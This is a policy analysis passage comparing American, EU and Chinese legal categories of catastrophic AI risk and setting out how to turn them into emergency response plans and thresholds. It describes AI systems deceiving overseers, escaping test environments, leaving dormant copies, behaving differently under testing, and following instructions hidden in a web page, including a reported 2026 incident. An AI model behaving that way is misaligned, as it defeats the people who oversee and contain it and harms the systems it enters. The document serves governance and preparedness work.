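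None of these definitions includes a number of victims. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of the harm themselves, and may express them in words such as "moderate" or "critical". This avoids California's problem of deciding whether an attack would injure 49 people or 51, but it makes it easier for two companies to reach different answers about similar models.

A signatory also has to look for risks beyond the four. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, threats to privacy, concentration of power and the welfare of animals ("non-human welfare" in the Code), and consider past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and sources of each possible risk. To be systemic, a risk must be specific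 to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A biased answer from a simple chatbot may be a real harm, but it would probably not count as a systemic risk.

The search lets a new danger enter the process before officials have named it, which neither SB 53 nor the federal order of June 2026 does. But the company that conducts the search has a commercial interest in finding few risks. The Code reduces this problem for the four named risks, because signatories must include them and define measurable risk tiers for each. For a risk that a company finds itself, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

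The European rules cover more models because their compute threshold is lower. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to concentrate on risks specific to the frontier. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. SB 53 gives California no such power.

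### China's three classes

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, sorts AI risks by where they arise. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, the first version had two classes of risk. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in an algorithm or insecure data, while application risks come from its use. Version 2.0 added "derivative" risks, which Zhang and colleagues call societal. These are effects of widespread AI adoption, including lost jobs, pressure on energy and resources, and harm to education.

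The new version of the framework covers nearly thirty risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, finds that it contains much more on catastrophic misuse than its predecessor. One passage in the framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" refers to dangerous knowledge getting out, for instance to terrorists who use an AI system to retrieve it. The framework discusses AI systems escaping human control separately, and a reader searching the English text for "loss of control" could easily confuse the two. The passage also adds missiles to the usual Western list but does not mention radiological weapons.

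The framework lists technical countermeasures for each risk. For weapons knowledge, developers should exclude sensitive material from the training data. For AI systems that escape control, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations. Open-weight models receive more attention than before because defects can spread from a base model to its descendants and criminals can retrain open-weight models. The countermeasure for spreading defects is much vaguer, since TC260 only recommends that developers assess them more thoroughly.

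None of this is law, so the framework is a better guide to what Chinese officials and experts worry about than to what a company must do. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards faster than the United States would, and note that TC260 invited organizations to help draft a standard for classifying and grading AI risks ten days after releasing version 2.0. China's binding AI rules currently focus on different dangers from California's, and their main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard with 31 risk categories, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability, and conclude that existing measures mostly address such harms rather than catastrophes.

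### Sorting by weapon, harm, capability or source

These texts classify the dangers in four main ways, usually in combination. Sorting by weapon is the oldest and the easiest to explain. Governments already have experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so it is clear who should receive a warning about one of them. The method works badly for dangers that have no familiar weapon, and the shared label "CBRN" can hide large differences between the four types. A model that gives real help with a toxic chemical may be no use to someone who wants a nuclear bomb, which also requires scarce material.

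Sorting threats by size of harm keeps small matters away from officials who deal with emergencies. California and New York do this after limiting their rules to certain routes to harm. The drawback is that somebody has to predict how large the harm will be. A developer can reasonably expect a model that finds software flaws to cause some damage, but predicting whether a single incident would cause more than $1 billion in damage is closer to guesswork.

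Capability is easier to measure before a release, and the Code relies on it heavily. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes offensive cyber ability, skill at manipulation, autonomous operation and the ability to evade oversight. Many of these abilities also have good uses, so a capability indicates only a possible danger. The Code also considers a model's tendencies, the tools it can use and how its developer releases it.

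The Chinese framework and the International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both sort risks mainly by source. The International Report divides them into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs. These classes resemble the Chinese ones, but the International Report separates criminal use from malfunctions that occur during honest use, while the Chinese application class can include both because the harm arises when someone uses the system.

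"Systemic" also means different things in different texts. The International Report uses it for broad effects on society and the economy, while the EU Code uses it for any sufficiently serious risk from the most advanced models, including the risk of a single terrorist attack.

Classifying threats by source is the most useful way to decide who should fix a problem, but investigators may need weeks to find the source of an attack, and a government cannot wait that long to choose a response. In the first hours, the government probably benefits more from knowing what the attack is damaging and whether it is still spreading.

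### A hospital attack under each text

Suppose a man with a grudge wants to disable a hospital group's computer network. He has little technical skill, but a frontier model finds weaknesses in the network and advises him at each stage. The hospitals lose access to their records and turn ambulances away, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries as a result.

The harm exceeds California's threshold, but the attack does not fit any of the listed routes. It involves no CBRN weapon. The man supervises the model, so it has not carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If he tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, a lawyer could argue that it evaded its developer's control. That would stretch the law's wording, because the man got around the restrictions and the model followed his instructions. New York's law will produce the same result from January 2027.

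If the man gives the model one instruction and goes to bed, the cyber route probably does apply, because the model then plans and carries out the attack without supervision. SB 53 does not define "meaningful", so it is unclear how often he would have to check the model's progress to take the attack outside the definition. Closer involvement by the attacker makes the event less likely to count, which is a strange result. The weapons route has no condition about supervision, so it would cover a model that merely advised a person on making a chemical weapon.

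New York's original text might have handled the advice better, because it counted conduct that would be aiding and abetting a crime, and helping an intruder could qualify. But the model also had to act with no meaningful human intervention, so a court would have had to decide whether a conversation with the criminal counts as intervention. The 60 injuries would also have fallen below that version's threshold of 100, so the harm would have qualified only if damages reached $1 billion.

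Under the EU Code, the man's attack is a fairly clear example of cyber offence, because the model has lowered the barriers for a malicious actor and hospitals are critical infrastructure. The only doubt is whether an attack on one group of hospitals is "large-scale" and "sophisticated". The company may also find the same scenario in its open search, under risks to public health or to critical sectors. Counting it twice adds some paperwork, but may bring in people who know how hospitals fail, whom a cybersecurity team might not think to consult.

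In China, the attack would be an application risk. If the model helped because of a defect in its safeguards, that defect would be an inherent risk, and a hospital system's overreliance on AI might create a derivative risk. A single event could therefore fall into all three classes. This overlap is harmless when the purpose is to find countermeasures, since each class suggests a different one, but it would make attacks harder to count.

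| Text | The man directs the attack with the model's advice | The model carries out the attack after one instruction | The model attacks the hospitals while doing an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE from January 2027 | Missed | Cyber route, if the harm could pass the floor | Cyber route and probably control route, with the same floor |
| RAISE as signed in 2025 | Arguable, as aiding a crime | Crime route, with a floor of 100 people or $1 billion | Crime route, if the conduct would be a crime of at least gross negligence in a human |
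| EU Code | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Loss of control and probably cyber offence |
| Chinese framework | Application risk | Application risk | Inherent and application risks |

The gap in the American texts matters less for testing than the table suggests, because a model that can guide a novice through a serious attack can often carry out much of the attack itself. A developer in California would probably have to examine the model's cyber abilities anyway. The gap matters more for safeguards, since close supervision of autonomous agents does little to stop a person who asks for advice and types the commands himself. To stop him, the developer needs to watch for suspicious users and refuse their requests, and SB 53 does not clearly require the developer's framework to cover those measures.

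None of the state rules would apply if the man used a smaller model, trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, warning in a message quoted by CSIS that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted. SB 53 kept the high compute threshold, and the legislature only acknowledged in its findings that smaller developers' models may require further legislation.

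### Why only some lists include manipulation

The European Commission justifies including manipulation by pointing to conversations over many turns in which users cannot reasonably detect the influence, and to possible damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Code's drafters also had a legal reason to include it, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk extends to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A list limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control would have left much of that definition without an example.

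Neither American state explains why its law omits manipulation, and the stated reasons for narrow laws are more general. California's findings call for "targeted interventions" that weigh the benefits of AI against material risks, and a California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Hochul's complaint about specificity applies especially to manipulation, because it is hard to write a rule that catches a dangerous propaganda tool and spares an effective advertising campaign. American protections for free speech probably discouraged legislators too. Politics also favored narrow laws. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while those closer to existing industry practice had become law.

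SB 53's harm threshold would exclude most manipulation even if legislators added manipulation to the routes to harm that the law covers. A model that shifts an election through millions of private conversations may kill nobody and destroy no property, and there is no single incident to report. Fraud is a partial exception because the law covers theft by false pretense when a model commits it without supervision. Such a fraud would qualify if it cost more than $1 billion in one incident.

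China has its own reasons for including wider social harms. Sheehan and Singer identify the Communist Party's control over information as a central concern, along with AI's effects on work and education. Version 2.0 of the framework warns of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" and of people losing the ability to learn and create independently. It also discusses emotional dependence on systems that behave like humans. A draft Chinese standard on classifying AI applications also covers "cognitive influence" and ethical harms, according to the business advisory site China Briefing.

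Such harms could reasonably be left off a list meant for emergencies. Job losses build up over years, and no agency can contain them overnight as it might contain a runaway agent. Listing them beside biological weapons could also obscure which entries need a plan this month. But omitting them gives developers less reason to look for them, and some forms of manipulation could be urgent, such as an attempt to deceive a head of state during a military crisis. The Code's definition explicitly covers that case by referring to high-stakes decision-makers.

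The European approach seems the better compromise, because it names one fairly specific kind of manipulation and leaves most other social harms to the open search. Even so, governments can use the category of "manipulation" for very different purposes. The EU wants to protect elections and free expression from hidden influence, while Chinese content rules protect the party's authority over what people read. A developer that sells in both markets might test its model's persuasiveness to meet both sets of rules, and find that an answer that satisfies one set violates the other.

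## Turning a category into a threat class for response planning

The attack on the hospital group counts as cyber offence under the EU Code and may fall outside California's definition, but neither result helps the official who answers the hospital's call. She needs to know whether the attack is still spreading, who can stop it and whom to contact next. To prepare her, planners have to divide the legal categories into threat classes, which are groups of cases that share the same warning signs, lead agency and response measures.

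Governments have playbooks for cyberattacks on infrastructure and coordination channels for nuclear threats, but no US federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Laws requiring developers to report incidents do not fill the gap, because "reporting is not response". China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

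### Five steps from a named danger to a plan

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, adapted scenario analysis, which security planners use to rehearse crises, to dangers from AI. Their method has five steps:

1. Name a threat to national security.
2. Describe a plausible situation in which it arises, including the details that would help or hinder the government.
3. List the ways officials could detect and investigate it.
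4. List the ways they could prevent it or respond to it.
5. Look for gaps in detection, response and general readiness.

Describing the situation takes the most work. For each threat, Wasil and colleagues set out what the model can do, how cautious its developer is, how the public regards AI and how much officials already understand. These details help planners identify precautions that a label such as "loss of control" would not suggest by itself. For example, if a scenario includes frightened employees who do not know whom to call, planners can see the need for a hotline.

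The scenarios have to be plausible, but nobody has to agree on how likely they are, so officials can prepare while experts are still arguing about the odds. Without agreed odds, however, the method cannot show which scenario to fund first. Federal emergency planners partly address this problem in their national threat assessment, which identifies the realistic threats that would be hardest to manage, the effects they would have and the abilities the country would need to cope. Wasil and colleagues recommend adding AI threats to that assessment.

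### Three emergencies and their gaps

The loss-of-control scenario begins inside an AI company that uses a new model to automate its own research. The new model makes research ten times faster, compared with two to three times for the previous model. Tests suggest that it can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find flaws in the software that contains it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. Within days or months, the staff no longer understand the experiments they are supposed to supervise.

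Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and convene AI and security experts within 48 hours of spotting the warning signs. They also speculate about later steps, including nationalized development and a treaty with China. But the government might struggle to get the warning at all. Employees would probably notice the danger first, and even under the 2023 order a company did not have to report a worrying ability it noticed outside a formal safety test. A junior official who heard of it might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is an emergency.

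In the theft scenario, the developer of a similar model intends to pause until it has adequate safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights first, probably with an insider's help. Intelligence agencies had picked up signs of the plan. Since nobody can take the weights back, the proposed measures are nearly all preventive: securing the data centre, disrupting the attacker's operations, and moving the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory. The main gap is in protection, because the company's security cannot stop a determined state and its cooperation with the intelligence agencies has not gone much beyond workshops and voluntary standards.

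In the biological scenario, a company decides that its model's safeguards are good enough and publishes the weights, against the advice of some of its scientists. A few months later, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The model then reduces the skill and money needed to make a biological weapon and helps buyers get past screening. The government in the scenario understands the danger quite well, with about 20 specialists at the American institute and 50 at the British one, but officials have little idea how to intervene.

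The ten recommendations follow from these failures. To detect threats sooner, Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An AI emergency unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's advisers. The government would also train more officials, write plans with agreed triggers, rehearse those plans, and decide in advance which agency does what. Finally, they propose stronger protection for model weights and faster communication with other countries.

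Some of these proposals would be much easier to adopt than others. An agency could add a few trained people to an existing hotline within months, while resident auditors would need either a new law or the companies' consent. The detection gap has also changed since 2024, because the federal reporting duty that the proposals were meant to strengthen has ended and the early access that replaced it depends on a model's cyber ability. A government interview programme would therefore be more valuable now than when Wasil and colleagues suggested it, especially for biological dangers.

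### Why theft fits no single category

The 2023 federal definition includes loss of control and biological weapons but not theft of model weights. None of the later federal lists includes theft of weights as a category either, which is reasonable because theft is only a step towards harm. Wasil and colleagues classify it as a cybersecurity threat, but that category covers how the thief gets the model and little of what happens next.

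Someone who steals a powerful model and runs it without adequate safeguards may lose control of it, or could keep control and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. The theft can therefore lead to harms in any of the main legal categories, and officials may not learn which for months. On the first day, they still have to find the intruder, establish what the intruder took and protect the remaining copies. These tasks are the same whatever the thief intends, so theft is a good threat class even though it is a poor legal category.

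A single category can also contain several threat classes. For example, the response to a model that helps with biological weapons depends on whether it runs only on its developer's servers or has been downloaded by thousands of people. The developer can switch off a hosted model within minutes, but once the model has been downloaded, the government has to rely on police, hospitals and companies that sell genetic material.

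### Facts that decide the class

Planners can sort most cases by asking who is acting, how quickly harm will follow, whether anyone can undo it, what the first warning sign will be, and who can stop it. These five questions are a synthesis of the planning literature, not an official test.

If a person is directing the model, police can look for him and the provider can close his account, but if the model is acting on its own, the response depends more on the developer's engineers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) further divides loss of control by whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it. For "adversarial" cases, it recommends escalation, with officials authorizing stronger measures step by step, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks. "Accidental" cases include large numbers of agents interacting too fast for people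 to supervise. These usually end once someone breaks the connection between the agents, so the paper recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges.

That distinction is helpful for buying equipment and drafting legal powers in advance. It is harder to apply during an incident, when officials may not know whether a system is resisting them or just malfunctioning. A circuit-breaker is designed for a quick reset, so it is usually a sensible first step in either case. But a weak first measure might give an adversarial system time to copy itself elsewhere, so a plan should specify how soon to escalate if the circuit-breaker fails.

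How quickly a threat causes harm determines which decisions can wait for a meeting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a comparison. Automated trading had taken years to spread, but American share indices plunged and recovered within half an hour, before any committee could have met. The crash temporarily erased almost $1 trillion in value. A model's help with a biological weapon would normally leave more time, because the person would still have to make the weapon, but an outbreak may be well advanced before doctors recognize it.

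Whether anyone can undo the harm affects how urgent a case is and how it ends. Gruetzemacher separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible, and reserves response plans for the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing beforehand in measures that would make recovery possible, such as shutdown controls at power stations that no software can override. This is a good way to allocate a budget, but in an emergency officials could rarely be certain that recovery was impossible, and they would have to try anyway.

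The earliest signal of a threat might be a test result months before any harm, an employee's complaint, an intercepted message or a failing power grid. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. It adds that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a reassuring test result may be weak evidence of safety. Lawmakers have moved faster than planners on loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists SB 53, the EU Code and a bill in the US Senate among the texts that mention it.

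Finally, planners need to know who can stop the danger, which is often a company. A cloud provider can refuse to host a model or disable one that is misbehaving, and a software maker can repair the flaw an attacker is using. If someone attacking hospitals relies on a commercial chatbot, its provider can cut off his access during the attack. If he has downloaded the model, the hospitals' own technicians are the main defence. These two cases need different response plans even though the victims and the legal category are the same.

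### Finding the places to intervene

Once planners know what kind of case they have, they can trace how it would unfold and look for places to interrupt it. Chin calls this risk pathway modelling and divides each pathway into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In the hospital case, the hazard is the model's ability to find weaknesses in a network, the event is the intrusion and the consequence is injury to 60 patients. Developers can reduce the hazard, technicians can prevent the event, and doctors can limit the consequence.

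Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent, whether a human or an AI acts, and whether one agent or many are involved. In this scheme, CBRN attacks are intentional misuse by humans, with a fairly direct route to harm. Cyberattacks are similar, except that an AI might carry them out alone and the damage depends heavily on the target. Loss of control can be sudden or gradual. In the sudden form, a single highly capable system acts against human interests, and the useful measures come early, such as halting development. In the gradual form, people come to depend on many systems until they can no longer manage without them. The hazard is the systems' general usefulness, which nobody wants to remove, so most of the measures come later and concern jobs and institutions.

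An emergency plan suits the sudden form of a threat much better than the gradual form, and some risks do not suit one at all. Chin finds that the environmental damage caused by data centres builds up continuously, with no single event that triggers it. An emergency office would have no moment at which to start work, so the problem belongs with energy and climate regulators.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use a longer chain, in which someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Much AI safety policy targets the early links by changing what models can do or who can have them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this will become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least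 $4.6 million, and a company's offer two years later to match its performance for a tenth of that. Governments could try to supervise every developer who can afford a given level of ability, but eventually there would be too many to supervise.

They propose instead that society adapt to abilities that have already spread, in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does. For the hospitals, avoidance might include a credible threat of prosecution. Defence would include repairing software and training staff to recognize deceptive emails. Remedies would include spare systems, paper records and an agreement with neighbouring hospitals to take ambulances. None of these measures depends on knowing which model the attacker used.

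The scheme is useful for finding gaps in a draft plan. For example, if a plan for stolen or published weights consists entirely of measures by the developer, little of it will still work once the weights are out. Adaptation also has limits. Hospitals can keep paper records for a few days during a cyberattack at modest cost, but no comparable preparation would make a severe engineered pandemic tolerable. The case for restricting the model itself is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.

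### Getting a finding to the right defenders

A plan also needs a way to report a dangerous capability to the people who can act on it. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed one in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* after interviewing 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing.

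In their scheme, "finders" are the developers, evaluators and independent researchers who discover that a model can do something dangerous. They report it to a coordinator, preferably in the government, who checks how serious it is and passes the report to "defenders" in the affected field. The defenders might be a government agency, the developer, a cloud provider or companies that make DNA to order. The scheme aims to give them as much time as possible before outsiders learn of the ability or get hold of a model that has it. Defenders lose most of this head start if criminals already know about the ability and can use the model.

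O'Brien and colleagues describe a cyber scenario. A company discovers partway through training that its model has become far better at finding and exploiting flaws in infrastructure software. It tells the coordinator, who informs CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council while the company strengthens its security. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several industries so that operators can fix them. When a hostile state develops a similar model a year later, the state's attacks achieve very little.

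The ending is optimistic because it assumes that the rival needs a whole year and that utilities and hospitals install the repairs they receive, which many are slow to do. But even partial repairs would leave the attacker with fewer targets, and the coordinator would be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office with 15 staff and about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually.

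The obstacles are more legal and organizational than financial. Companies fear leaks of trade secrets. A researcher who tests whether a model reveals nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving the answer. Deception and autonomous operation also fit poorly into any existing agency's duties, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the coordinator handle these "residual" risks until someone more suitable takes them on. That would make someone responsible for them, though a small office that mainly sorts reports would be poorly placed to handle an emergency.

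The closest thing the United States has built is a narrower body, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form. The White House launched it in July 2026 as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it can coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them, and that the administration had not named an agency to run it from day to day. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in helping organizations decide what to fix first.

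Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software repairs, whereas coordinated disclosure deals with the abilities of models. The two overlap when a model finds a software flaw, but a researcher who discovered that a model gives useful advice about a pathogen would have no reason to report it to Gold Eagle.

### Who leads under existing plans

The United States already divides responsibility for the emergencies that a model might help cause. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in 2016, the FBI leads the investigation of the attacker in a significant cyber incident, and the Department of Homeland Security leads the effort to help victims secure their systems. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now does most of that work. In a biological emergency, the Department of Health and Human Services leads on public health and medical care, and the FBI investigates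 if someone caused the outbreak deliberately. The FBI also investigates nuclear and radiological attacks, with help from technical specialists at the Energy Department.

All these arrangements begin with an attack, an outbreak or some other real-world event. A laboratory finding that a model could help cause such an event comes earlier, and it is much less clear who should act on it. O'Brien and colleagues propose CISA for cyber findings and suggest HHS as a main defender for biological ones. For loss of control, they think the developer is probably the most important first responder because it can contain or retire the model. Existing plans have no obvious counterpart to this role, since none deals with a product that its developer can no longer control.

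The 2026 measures have made leadership in cyber cases less clear by dividing the work among the Treasury, NSA and CISA. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the administration's latest AI security project. If CISA has no part in the planning, it can hardly lead on the first day of an emergency.

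Developers need response plans too. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) recommended that NIST ask developers to prepare for dangerous abilities in their models as well as attacks on their own systems. The plans would set thresholds for action on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and model autonomy, and the measures would extend to permanently withdrawing a model. Developers would share their plans with the relevant agencies, which could then find problems before an emergency, such as two plans that depend on reaching the same person.

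### Three cases in one plan

The table illustrates these ideas with three invented cases and is not a government plan. The choice of CISA and HHS follows the proposals of O'Brien and colleagues and the broad division of work in existing plans, but the triggers, first-day measures and end conditions are new. An agency adopting them would first have to check every role against the current federal cyber, biological and nuclear plans.

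| | Unreleased model that can break into infrastructure | Downloadable model that helps with a biological weapon | Agent that has escaped from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Testers confirm that the model can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used control software | Government specialists confirm that users can remove the safeguards and that the model then gives substantial uplift | Logs show that an agent has entered outside systems without instructions and may still have access |
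| First notice | From the developer to CISA | From an outside researcher to CAISI, which tells HHS | From the developer, a cloud provider or a victim to CISA |
| Lead agency | CISA; the FBI leads the investigation if someone attacks | HHS; the FBI leads the investigation if there are signs of a plot | Nobody by existing plan; provisionally CISA, with the developer carrying out containment |
| First-day measures | The developer restricts access and delays release; CISA repeats the test and privately warns the software's makers | Websites remove the model if they agree; DNA suppliers tighten screening; officials keep the method confidential | The developer stops the agent, cancels its passwords and keys, preserves the logs and looks for copies; CISA warns the owners of affected systems |
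| End condition | Operators of the most important systems have installed repairs, and a new test fails to break in | Better screening and disease monitoring are working, and specialists judge the remaining uplift to be low | The developer has accounted for every copy and key, outside experts agree, and someone has found the cause |

The infrastructure case is the easiest because nobody has attacked yet and the developer still controls the model. Even so, officials must tell enough people about the flaws to get them repaired, and each person they tell might leak the information. CISA should probably tell the software's makers first and wait to tell the operators until a repair is ready, unless it sees signs that an attacker already knows about the flaws.

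In the biological case, the condition for ending the emergency matters most. No agency can recover every copy of the model, so waiting until the model is gone would keep the emergency open for ever. Officials instead have to decide when the surrounding defences are good enough to return to ordinary monitoring. They may get this wrong, particularly if a later technique lets people get more help from the same weights, so the plan should let officials reopen the case without starting again.

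Responders need to act quickly against the escaped agent, but stopping the visible copy is not enough. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the incident from continuing, from neutralization, which removes its cause. He warns that if officials relax containment before neutralization is complete, they will be back where they started. Neutralizing an accidental escape may only require correcting a setting. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind, so the table requires someone other than the developer to confirm that the search for them is complete.

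Theft could turn any of these cases into a different one. If someone steals the unreleased model, delaying its release no longer protects anybody, and the FBI and intelligence agencies have to join the response at once. The repair work continues, but there is less time for it. Planners could handle this by writing a theft supplement that officials add to whichever plan they are already using.

### When the real event differs

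Officials who plan around scenarios may prepare carefully for an emergency that never happens and then misread the one that does. Detail makes this worse, because a vivid story feels more likely than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Wasil and colleagues concede that "reality will always fail to conform perfectly to a scenario", and describe their own account of an AI takeover as quite unlikely in its particulars. Chin warns that each pathway covers only one of many ways a risk could develop, and that several risks may occur together.

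Events in 2026 partly tested the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, in which a brilliant research system gradually wins over the company's executives. That year, Claude models entered outside systems from test environments. The scenario was a poor forecast, but it led to some good preparations. An official who expected events to follow it would have looked in the wrong place, and a proposal to nationalize AI development would not have helped the organizations whose systems the models had entered. But a staffed hotline, a list of contacts and a clear lead agency would have been useful in both cases.

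Several researchers put more weight on general readiness. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about AI scenarios calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Chatham House, writing about international crises, recommends modular tools that organizations can prepare in advance and activate when needed.

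General readiness is a sound aim, but it is difficult to achieve without planning for specific scenarios. A hospital that wants to be resilient has to imagine a power cut or an epidemic to decide whether to buy generators or protective masks. Scenarios also make it easier to spot disagreements beneath general commitments. Two departments can easily agree to "coordinate" but have much more trouble agreeing on which of them will call the AI company involved. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's top officials, where they have to recommend a response to an AI crisis.

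Planners can reduce the danger by changing one fact of the scenario at a time and checking which measures still apply. Suppose the escaped agent turns out to be following instructions that a criminal hid in a web page. Officials should still stop the agent, preserve the logs and warn the victims, but the FBI now has a suspect to find. If the weights are also public, stopping one copy achieves much less. Measures that still apply after most of these changes belong in a common set that officials can start before they know the threat class. The others should wait for the fact that justifies them, such as evidence that a person is directing the agent.

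The first classification should therefore be provisional, with a named official responsible for reviewing it after a few hours and a simple procedure for handing over the lead. This takes some time and may annoy the agency that loses the case, but it is better than leaving HHS in charge of what has become a criminal investigation, or asking a developer to switch off a model that is running on computers the developer doesn't control.

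## Thresholds and hazard levels within a category

In the invented biological case above, the plan starts when government specialists confirm that a downloadable model gives "substantial uplift", but two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it does. Officials use categories to identify what kind of danger a model poses, and thresholds to decide when that danger is serious enough to act on. Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model, while developers set them by what the model can do. In November 2026, an unsigned proposal circulated in Washington for a common federal scale modeled on those used in nuclear safety and laboratory biology.

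### Training compute

California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as Biden's order did, and the European Union sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>. Only Biden's order also had a lower threshold for biological models.

For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total number of training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is well over the European threshold and just under the American one. A developer can do this calculation before renting any computers, when capability tests are impossible because the model doesn't exist yet.

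Compute is nonetheless a weak proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, an ability that takes 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in four years, far below California's line and right on Europe's. Distillation can also give a small model much of a large one's skill. After training, a developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to better tools, and neither adds to the training total. The total is also no guide to the kind of danger. A model trained on every biology paper its developer could find may have the same compute figure as one trained with all such papers removed.

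These weaknesses are tolerable if regulators use compute only to decide which models to examine, but much more serious if they never examine models below the compute threshold.

### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

A capability threshold describes something a model can do and ties safeguards to it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, which most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. None of the four federal lists includes the automation of AI research, although a model that speeds up the development of its successors could lead to models that cross a company's other thresholds before testers catch up.

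OpenAI's biological threshold is fairly typical. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If testers compared each new model with the best chatbot already on sale, each might add only a little, and the public could go from no help to expert help without any model reaching the threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. A model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the next level, "Critical", where OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

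METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets a more exact threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold is meant to identify models that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves for no more than human experts would cost. In practice, a model meets it by solving offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with a success rate of 50%. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced cyber abilities. METR warns that these example safeguards may be insufficient.

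Testers can apply "eight hours" and "half the time" much more easily than "meaningful help". But choosing eight hours rather than four or forty is still a judgement, and a practice challenge is easier than attacking an actively defended network. A model that fails half the time may also be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

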